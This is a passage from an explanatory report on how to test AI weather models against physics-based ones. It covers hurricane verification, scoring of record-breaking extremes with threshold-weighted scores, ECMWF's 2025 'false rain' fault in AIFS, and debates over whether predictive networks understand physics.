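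On this evidence, a wind farm that already corrects its forecasts locally would have little reason to prefer either ensemble for next week's wind. A user who takes the raw numbers would do better with the physics-based one. But the test covered a single autumn, and ECMWF researchers, using different stations and an earlier, longer period, had found the AI ensemble ahead in the tropics and most of the Northern Hemisphere. The safest approach for an organisation is to repeat the test at the places it cares about, with forecasts in the form it will use, raw or locally corrected.

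Case studies can show what averages hide, such as whether a forecast map looks like weather at all. Moldovan and colleagues examined the storm that flooded parts of Queensland, Australia, in February 2025. Two days before, both AIFS and the IFS predicted more than 300 mm of rain in a day in some areas. In a second case, a record-breaking snowfall on the US Gulf Coast, AIFS picked up the event ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS. Both results are encouraging, but the developers chose the cases, and two successes can't show how often the model predicts a snowstorm that never arrives. A weather service could ask for a list of cases chosen in advance, including false alarms.

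### Running a new version beside the old one

The last stage before adoption is to run the new model live while people still rely on the old one. ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day in October 2023, about 16 months before making it operational. A parallel run tests the starting data, the computers and the delivery of files as well as the forecasts.

A weather model's forecasts can get worse when its inputs change, even if the model itself stays the same. This happened when ECMWF was preparing its 2026 upgrade of the IFS, which was designed to treat sea ice and the ocean better. AIFS takes its starting state from the IFS, and it had learned from the old version's analyses. When ECMWF started the existing AIFS from the new analyses, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%, according to Clare and colleagues.

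ECMWF therefore trained AIFS v2 partly on five months of data from the prototype IFS. It ran the new systems in parallel with the existing ones and introduced them together on 12 May 2026, after a trial phase that began on 19 February. ECMWF's *Scorecard* of the upgrade compares two forecasts a day from January to March 2026, at lead times of one to ten days, with both analyses and observations.

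The new version is less smooth, and its squared errors are slightly larger. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, still consider it more useful. This is a judgement, but a reasonable one, because squared error favours smooth forecasts. A buyer who looked only at the headline score might have rejected the better product. They also report that temperature errors over the Arctic rose by 30% when measured against the analyses, though the increase was less evident against observations. The five months of training data did not cover a full year, and the team expects more data to help. AIFS v2 was also the first version to forecast ocean waves, and its errors in wave height were about 10% lower than those of the new IFS.

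### WeatherNext and the hurricane seasons

Hurricanes are a harder test than daily temperature, because there are few of them and both their track and strength matter. WeatherNext Cyclones works in six-hour steps on a 28 km grid, much as AIFS does. Its developers also trained it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it predicts each storm's position, peak wind and size directly.

In a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026, Alet and colleagues tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. The baselines included ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model gained more than 24 hours on average for track, intensity and wind structure, so its three-day forecasts were as good as the earlier models' two-day forecasts.

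Two features of the test affect how far that figure can be trusted. The paired comparisons included a case only if the storm still existed at the time being forecast and every model had predicted it, so models weren't penalized for missing a storm or predicting one that didn't exist. Some comparisons also set the average of the WeatherNext ensemble against a single run of HAFS. Averaging cancels random errors, which gives an ensemble an advantage, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge. The track comparison with ECMWF's ensemble doesn't have this problem, because both sides are averages.

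The NHC tested the model in live use during the 2025 season, independently of those historical runs. Its verification procedure has several safeguards that other services could copy. It compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, and it scores what forecasters could have used when they wrote their forecast. The noon run of the main American physics-based model, the GFS, finishes about an hour after the NHC has issued its forecast, so the NHC shifts the previous run to match the storm's current position and strength.

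The NHC also allows for easy and difficult seasons by calculating skill relative to a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a program that uses the storm's recent movement and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the current atmosphere. In the eastern North Pacific in 2025, the official track forecasts set accuracy records from one to five days ahead. The baseline's errors were also 5–15% smaller than usual at most lead times, so the storms were somewhat easier to predict.

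Cangialosi and colleagues report that DeepMind's model still beat those record-setting forecasts from two to five days ahead. In the Atlantic, its lead was slight and limited to the first three days. The official forecast's average track error there ranged from 37 km at 12 hours to 300 km at five days. For Atlantic intensity, the official forecast beat every model at 12 hours and four days, and roughly tied with DeepMind's at other times.

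These results deserve more weight than the developers' own, though two of the NHC report's authors also worked on the *Nature* paper. The 240 Atlantic forecasts are a smaller sample than they seem, because they covered only 13 storms and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model wasn't available for them.

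Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, was difficult to forecast. The winds steering it were weak, and the models disagreed widely. Four days before landfall, the NHC predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its forecast was off by only about 20 km, according to slides from NOAA. DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecasts or slightly better, and considerably better than any other individual model. The GFS kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea. Its five-day forecasts were off by more than 800 km on average, a meteorologist told Gizmodo.

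Other AI models were much worse at predicting a storm's strength. ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes its intensity forecasts as having essentially no skill. AI isn't the only cause, because Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no intensity skill. A global grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's small core properly, and squared-error training probably makes the AI models' predicted storms weaker still. WeatherNext uses a similar grid, so its training on recorded peak winds is a likely reason for its better results, although Google DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand how the model is so accurate at that resolution.

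*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for ECMWF's model. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut intensity errors to about a third, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). So far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful, and it has not yet been proven over a live season.

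The evidence for 2026 is preliminary because the NHC publishes its full verification after the season. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days, according to figures Lowry obtained from James Franklin. Franklin is a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of the *Nature* paper.

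Hurricane Isaias then hit Destin, Florida, in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a ranking of the ensembles by energy score, which works like the CRPS but uses distances on a map. DeepMind's versions came first, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and the United States, with both physics-based ensembles far behind. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, a dangerous error for a county that needs two or three days to evacuate. HurriLab, which did the analysis, belongs to Wallace Hogsett, who led the NHC's adoption of AI models and also worked on the *Nature* paper.

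The case for DeepMind's model is now strong for storm tracks, because it has led in historical tests and in two live seasons, across more than one ocean. The case is weaker for intensity, where the official forecast and the best consensus aids have matched or beaten it.

Average error also leaves out how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much lower than the NHC's, but its early forecasts changed far more between runs. An official who orders an evacuation because of one run and then sees the storm turn away in the next may hesitate to order another. The NHC already measures these changes for its own forecasts and several older models, and anyone testing an AI model for evacuation decisions should measure them too.

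## Testing a weather model on events outside the record

A physics-based model uses the same equations for a 45 °C day as for a 35 °C day, even at a place that has never reached 45 °C. An AI weather model relies on patterns from about four decades of past weather, so its forecasts could go wrong near the limits of that record. Events outside the record are rare, but they tend to catch people unprepared, and some kinds are becoming more common. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

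Between April and October 2026, researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about how well AI models forecast events outside the record. Much of the disagreement turned out to be about how the forecasts were scored.

### Record heat, cold and wind

The case against the AI models comes mainly from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value over land in 2020 as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so a single heatwave can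 produce many records.

The AI models mostly beat HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts have an implicit limit near the most extreme value in the training data. They found the same pattern in 2018.

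In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

Comparing finished models can't easily show whether a cap exists, because their training data differ in ways nobody controlled. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the data on purpose. They trained one version of an AI model called FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly means excluding cyclones of Category 3 or above on the five-category scale. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version with a random quarter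 missing and the strong cyclones left in.

The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The full and control versions forecast their strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version that had never trained on strong cyclones, strengthening slowed sharply at around 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below about 970 hPa. When started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

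Nothing in the output indicated the error. This version scored about the same as the full version on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks, so it would have passed the usual tests.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions that each left out strong cyclones from just one ocean basin. These versions still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, and for 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific their forecasts were similar to the full version's. All the versions had trained on deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but those storms work differently and didn't help.

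This is the clearest evidence that an AI weather model can fail beyond its training data. But the test covered only one fairly old model and required it to extrapolate across a large gap, from Category 2 to Category 5. The next record storm will probably exceed past storms by less than that.

### Dubai's rainfall and the meaning of "unprecedented"

On 16 April 2024, a station in the United Arab Emirates measured 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport had 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier.

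In ERA5, which averages over large areas, rainfall from the storm peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours across a 100 km square around Dubai. The highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, according to *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well. FuXi got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 mm.

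The title names two ways an AI model might do this. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found many such storms between 20°N and 50°N in the training data. They also found that GraphCast's and AIFS's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depended on conditions across a very wide area, and they ran a fine-tuning experiment with altered training data. The results suggested translocation and gave no evidence of extrapolation. A conclusive test would require retraining the models from scratch without the storms elsewhere, which was too expensive.

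A local record can be familiar weather to a global model, a point that *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also makes. A January heat record in Siberia, for example, may be a temperature that occurs every year somewhere else. A storm can also be unfamiliar to a model without breaking any record for wind or pressure, for instance if it turns suddenly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on these rare storms.

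### Why scoring only the records is misleading

Testing forecasts of records only on the days when records fell makes even a perfect forecast look bad.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of summer day, a model forecasts a temperature with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that real temperatures on such days follow exactly that bell curve. The old record is 40 °C, and about 16% of the days beat it. The average temperature on those days is

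38 + 2 × φ(1)/[1 − Φ(1)] ≈ 41 °C

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below a given point. The 1 appears because 40 °C is one standard deviation above the mean. Anyone who checks only the record days will therefore find the mean forecast about 3 °C too cold, although no one could have improved on it with the information available.

The apparent error also grows with the margin. The same forecast looks 3.9 °C too cold on days above 41 °C and 4.7 °C too cold on days above 42 °C. This resembles the pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a cap, so the pattern alone isn't enough to establish a cap.

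A forecaster could improve the score on record days by forecasting 41 °C every day. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred rewards people for forecasting extremes too often, because false alarms are left out of the score.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and added checks that count false alarms, and HRES still outperformed the AI models. But in most of their comparisons, they judged HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis and the AI models against ERA5, a common practice that greatly affects the comparison.

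### A score for the extremes that counts every day

A threshold-weighted score avoids the dilemma. It is the CRPS with the range below a chosen threshold u left out:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz, for z from u upwards

The symbols mean the same as in the full CRPS. Another way to get the same number is to raise every value below u to u, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. For cold records, the range runs downwards from u.

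The threshold has to come from past data, and every day has to count. If the day stays below 40 °C, the forecast still pays for whatever probability it gave to temperatures above 40 °C. The example shows the effect:

| Forecast issued for every such day | Average error on days above 40 °C | Expected twCRPS over all days (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: mean 38 °C, standard deviation 2 °C | About 3 °C too cold | 0.15 °C |
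| Inflated: mean 41 °C, standard deviation 2 °C | Almost none | 0.59 °C |

The score does ignore differences below the threshold, so testers need the ordinary CRPS as well.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used this score to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The four were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of an earlier DeepMind model. The researchers used ensembles because an ensemble can give a record some probability even when the ensemble average is well below that record.

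The thresholds start at the 1979–2021 record for each place and month, then move outwards in steps based on how much the yearly extremes there usually vary. "Far beyond" in the table means two standard deviations past the record. The percentages compare the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores with the physics-based ensemble's, using ERA5 as the truth.

| | 2 days ahead, at the old record | 2 days ahead, far beyond it | 10 days ahead, at the old record | 10 days ahead, far beyond it |
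|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better | 55–62% better | 2–10% better | 26–46% better |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 20–42% better | 9–17% better | Three better, one 4% worse |
| Wind | Three 16–19% better, GenCast-mini 29% worse | Three better, GenCast-mini 36% worse | Three better, GenCast-mini worse | One better, two about 5% worse, GenCast-mini worse |

A model that could not predict values beyond the old record would be unlikely to do this well on cold. The heat results are harder to interpret. In two-day forecasts, the physics-based ensemble overestimated the probability of heat far beyond the record by a factor of about eight, and most of the AI ensembles' advantage came from days when no such heat occurred. In the 28 cases when it did occur, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one.

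Avoiding false alarms matters because people may stop acting on warnings that keep proving wrong. But a health service that wants to know whether it will be warned of the next deadly heatwave also needs to look at those 28 cases, which are too few to settle the question. For cold, the AI ensembles also did better on the events that happened. WeatherNext 2's average score on the most extreme ones was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

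A companion study of heat had more favourable results. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble, WeatherGen, with the physics-based ensemble for 2022. This time the true temperatures came from ECMWF's operational analysis. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble improved its score by 14%. Measurements from weather stations supported the results.

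Wessel and colleagues also counted the heat records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble, so a forecaster would have seen no sign of them. The share was 39–45% for the physics-based ensemble and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2, at 9–16%. Because the count covers only records that occurred, an ensemble could lower its share just by spreading its members more widely, which is a good reason to read the count alongside the Brier score.

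### How the metric reverses the ranking

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the metric. It compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on record-breaking events in 2022, and judged all four against the same ECMWF analysis. One co-author, Zhongwei Zhang, had also led the April study.

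When they scored only observed records, HRES generally won, as in April. When they used a threshold-weighted version of squared error, HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. The counts of misses and false alarms explain why:

| Record | Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
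| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES predicts more records, so it catches more of them and also raises more false alarms. Scoring only the observed records ignores those false alarms. The threshold-weighted squared error instead penalizes false alarms more than misses, three times as much when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. Neither metric suits a county that would act on a small chance of disaster, because its cost-loss ratio (C/L) is low and a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

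Biegert and colleagues then adjusted each model's forecasts statistically to see how much information they contained. Most of the differences shrank, although Pangu-Weather remained the least informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had used a similar method and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. Both studies fitted the adjustment to the same data they used for scoring, so they measure what a forecast could achieve after adjustment. A weather service would have to fit its adjustment to past years and might improve its forecasts less.

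### Doubts that the new studies leave

A single run picked at random from a perfect ensemble would also look 3 °C too cold on the April record days, on average, so HRES's smaller errors must have a cause besides the forecaster's dilemma. For heat, part of that cause may be that HRES predicts too many records. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of heat records. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which isn't smoothed towards the average. That can only be part of the explanation, because a run picked at random would be warmer than the average only about half the time. HRES must also run warmer than the ensemble on those days or contain information that the average lacks.

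For wind, HRES predicted about the right number of records in 2022, so overforecasting is a less likely explanation for its advantage. When Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the 2020 forecasts, HRES still had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records, whichever dataset they used as the truth. The gains of the AI ensembles also fade for deep wind records, so wind is the weakest part of the case for AI models.

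The choice of reference dataset mattered most for temperature. In two-day forecasts of the same heat and cold records from 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all beat HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES beat all three when ECMWF's operational analysis was. The datasets also differ in which records were broken. In 2022, ERA5 had 5,129 cases of record heat and 2,971 of record wind, while the operational analysis exceeded the same thresholds 3,514 times for heat and 5,838 times for wind.

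Measured against the operational analysis, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage for heat at the old record, though they mostly regained it further out. The two October ensemble studies also differ on the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it underforecast record heat, which occurred about 1.5 times as often as its probabilities implied. The study that found eightfold overforecasting used a different reference dataset, a coarser grid and more extreme thresholds. It would be unwise to use either figure to correct a live forecast without checking it locally.

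All three October studies tested on 2022, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used three different years. *Beyond the record* used grid cells about 165 km wide at the equator and temperature and wind at only two times each day, which is too coarse to capture gusts, a heatwave's duration or the hottest part of a city. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a separate test on 178 tropical cyclones, is encouraging because the two operational AI ensembles it tested outperformed the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than across the globe.

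None of the three October studies covered rain, and the April study left it out because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues found that AI models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. Combining AI models with physics-based ones may improve forecasts. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, one team fed a regional physics-based model with output from Pangu-Weather instead of the American GFS. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from three days ahead to 8.5, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*.

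Engelke's conclusion now looks too strong for heat, where AI ensembles have had better proper scores when checked against both reference datasets and against station observations. It remains reasonable for wind. The FourCastNet experiment is still a good reason to keep a physics-based model running for storms unlike anything in the training data.

### A test protocol for rare events

A weather service could test a model on out-of-record events as follows.

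1. **Fix the events first.** Set thresholds for each place and month from past data before looking at any forecast, including some well beyond the record. Check when each model's training data end, because a "new" record may be in them.
2. **Look for similar events elsewhere.** Note whether the training data contain an equally strong event of the same type in another region. Report the events with no close match separately, since they are the real test of extrapolation. Include unusual behaviour, such as sudden turns, as well as extreme values.
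3. **Compare the same kind of forecast.** Set ensembles against ensembles, and apply the same local correction to both if users will receive corrected forecasts. Fit the correction on earlier years.
4. **Score every day.** Use the threshold-weighted CRPS for the extremes and the ordinary CRPS for everything else. Then list misses, false alarms and the ratio of forecast to observed records, so that readers can see where a better score came from.
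5. **Change the truth.** Repeat the scoring with a second analysis and with station measurements. If the ranking reverses, report that as the result.
6. **Count weather events, not grid cells.** Thousands of neighbouring cells in one heatwave are closer to one case than to thousands. Use several years, and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole blocks of time.
7. **Withhold extremes from training where the budget allows.** Retrain a smaller version of the model without the strongest events and see whether it fails, and whether anything in its output gives a warning.
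8. **Agree on the decision rule in advance.** State how many extra false alarms users would accept to avoid one miss. If there are too few events to choose between the models, keep the physics-based forecast available for those events and continue collecting cases.

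## What is lost when prediction replaces understanding

Test scores show how well a machine predicts. People also use their understanding of the atmosphere, a reactor or a rover for other jobs, and four of them matter in a hand-over:

- explaining why something happens, such as why a hurricane turned north;
- finding the cause when a system goes wrong;
- knowing when a method will stop working;
- working out what would happen if somebody changed something, such as the flow of coolant through a reactor.

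### What an accurate black box can supply

A black box is a system whose users see what goes in and what comes out but can't follow the steps in between. If a program gave only a hurricane's future position, forecasters could not use it to explain the storm's path. But AI weather models produce whole maps of wind, pressure and humidity, on which a forecaster can see, for example, an area of high pressure weakening and the storm turning through the gap.

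That explains the storm, but not why the network weakened the high pressure. In a public-radio story that KJZZ republished, Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, said that meteorologists don't know why AI models get a particular forecast right or wrong. The maps can also contradict each other. ECMWF notes that AIFS has no hard physical rules tying its variables together and has sometimes forecast rain without cloud.

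Even the general reasons for AIFS's success are partly unknown. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, found that successive forecasts for the same moment changed less in AIFS than in the physics-based IFS. Errors also grew more slowly in AIFS, apparently around rainy weather systems. He left open whether AIFS does better because it smooths out unpredictable detail or because it has smaller systematic errors, a distinction that matters to users who need the detail.

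Comparing a black box's forecasts with outcomes can show that it has gone wrong, but finding the cause takes other knowledge. Testing can also show the conditions in which it works, but only if somebody thinks to test them. People who understand a method can sometimes tell without testing whether it will work. For example, an engineer who knows that a cooling formula assumes liquid water knows that it will fail once the water boils.

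A black-box model will produce an output for any "what if" question that a user can express as an input, but the output may be wrong. For example, the number of open umbrellas is a good guide to whether it's raining, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. A network trained only to predict isn't specifically trained to distinguish causes from correlations, so it can confuse the two, roughly as AIFS did in 2025.

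### The false rain of 2025

The version of AIFS that became operational in February 2025 was the first to include soil moisture, which is useful for forecasting drought. Pinnington says it performed well at first, but then blobs of rain began to appear on its maps far from any weather system. He calls this fault "Rain Pox" in his slides.

ECMWF describes AIFS forecasts in which rain built up day after day under high pressure and cloudless skies. The excess was commonly 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. It kept appearing at the same grid points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia, though not in every forecast. Where real rain was coming, AIFS seemed to add the false rain to it, which made the fault harder to see.

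Part of the cause was an upgrade of the IFS that had changed the soil moisture in the analyses AIFS starts from. This was probably Cycle 49r1, which ECMWF introduced in November 2024. *Recent progress and outlook for the ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System* (Roberts, Rabier and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cycle 49r1 made soils drier overall and more variable from place to place. AIFS had trained on data up to 2022, so its starting data no longer matched its training data.

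The rest of the cause was a relationship the network had learned between soil moisture and rain. Rain wets the soil within hours, and wet soil can feed later rain through evaporation, though that effect is usually weaker. Because the two occur together in the training data, soil moisture can serve as a clue to rain. AIFS relied on this clue too heavily and in effect produced rain because of the state of the soil. The upgrade probably gave some grid points soil values that the network associated with rain, regardless of the atmospheric conditions above them.

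ECMWF traced this to the loss function, which gave soil moisture too much weight. It trained a new version with that weight reduced by a factor of 100, changing as little else as possible, to encourage the network to learn the dominant relationship, in which rain wets the soil. The false rain disappeared. ECMWF put this version into operation on 31 July 2025 according to its own notice, or on 27 August according to Moldovan and colleagues.

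Pinnington also lists a correction to the starting data, apparently the emergency fix to soil moisture in the IFS that ECMWF made on 14 May 2025. ECMWF later apologised to users for not telling them sooner. The physics-based model also had a soil problem of its own, and the people who ran it needed months to deal with it.

### What the diagnosis required people to know

Someone with a basic knowledge of meteorology had to recognise the rain as false before any rain gauge confirmed it. Rain needs rising moist air, and under high pressure the air is usually sinking.

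The false rain also kept returning to the same places, which was another clue. Because weather moves, a fault fixed to particular points suggests a cause related to the ground. To trace the fault to soil moisture, someone also had to know that the IFS upgrade had changed it, and the people most likely to know were those who maintain the physics-based model. Someone also had to know which way the main effect runs to judge the learned relationship unphysical, and how the training program weighted each variable to repair it.

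A national weather service or energy company that received only the finished AIFS forecasts could have spotted the false rain. It would have struggled to do more, because the rest of the knowledge it needed was inside ECMWF.

Average scores would have done little to reveal the fault. AIFS has more than 500,000 grid points, so even 100 faulty ones would be about 0.02% of the grid. ECMWF describes the repaired model's skill as equivalent to the old one's, which suggests that the fault had little effect on the scores.

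Nobody needed to follow the network's individual weights to find this cause, but ECMWF had to retrain the whole network to fix the problem. In a physics-based model, engineers can often rewrite just the faulty routine. The retrained network was slightly different everywhere, so users had reason to repeat their own tests.

ECMWF has not explained every fault in its AI forecasts. Its *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* records false patterns in the AI ensemble's pressure and temperature forecasts over high ground, mostly more than ten days ahead. AIFS Single has a persistent error in its forecasts of sunlight reaching the ground around the Horn of Africa. ECMWF lists both problems as under investigation.

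### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

It is hard to test whether a network has learned the laws behind atmospheric data, because nobody can write down the full answer to compare it with. Planetary orbits are much simpler. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

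In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems not in its training data.

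The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on the planet at each point. Newton's law gives that force as

F = G × M × m / r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A student who already understood gravity would need few examples. The network's forces were poor. When the researchers had a program search for the formula that best fitted them, it found laws that bore no resemblance to Newton's and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

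This is one case of a general test that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Any learner that has only a few examples must guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. The probe trains the network on many small, invented datasets that all obey the same underlying rules, then checks whether its guesses obey them too. Where the answers are just yes or no, it uses two measures:

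- respecting state = how often two inputs that are really in the same state get the same answer;
- distinguishing state = how often two inputs in different states get different answers.

A network that always answered "yes" would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. For orbits, the state consists of relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers compared the network with an ideal learner that knew this state and found only a weak resemblance. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task. They also found that networks that did better on the probe did better at new tasks that depended on the underlying rules, so the failure has practical consequences.

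Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that much of the failure came from how the experiment presented the data. The experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training on 20 billion symbols, it still had only a blurred map of space, and without a good map it could hardly learn a law about distance.

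Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They added small random errors to the past positions during training to make the network robust to its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. They then measured how accurately they could read various quantities from the network's internal activity, using R², a score on which 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
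|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The reason lies in how a planet's next position depends on the last two. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, which comes from the force, to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve.

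The less Newtonian network predicted better because fitting a whole ellipse averages out small errors. Someone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented force less well.

In their reply, Liu and colleagues make a good case that transformers can learn a Newtonian force, but they don't fully answer the original test. They rely on reading quantities from the network's activity, but Vafa and colleagues point out that this can't show the network uses them. People who already knew Newton's mechanics also chose to use two past positions and to look for force. Every orbit in the reply's main dataset was around a sun of the same mass, so the experiment can't show whether the network could work out the effect of a heavier one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they are speculating when they say a Newtonian network would cope better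 with unfamiliar cases.

AIFS also receives two past states. The atmosphere is too complicated for the orbit results to apply directly, but they are a good reason not to infer understanding from accurate predictions.

### Whether opacity is the real problem

Philosophers have argued about what a user has to know before a model provides understanding. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything relevant to whether its result can be trusted. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know all of this. The definition applies to the IFS as well as to AIFS, because nobody can follow a billion variables through ten days of calculated weather.

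Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is not opacity by itself but "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the patterns in a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. A network that identifies skin cancer from photographs has fairly good links, since doctors have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance indicates disease, but a network meant to detect sexual orientation from faces lacks comparable evidence.

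The false rain supports Sullivan's view. AIFS's weights were as hard to follow after the repair as before it. The fault lay in the link between soil and rain, which meteorologists could judge without examining the network's internals.

They could do so because the physics was intelligible to them in Henk de Regt's sense. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he treats a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. A forecaster who sees high pressure and doubts that it will rain is doing this. On this view, understanding is partly a skill, so an organisation can have the equations after losing the people who could use them this way.

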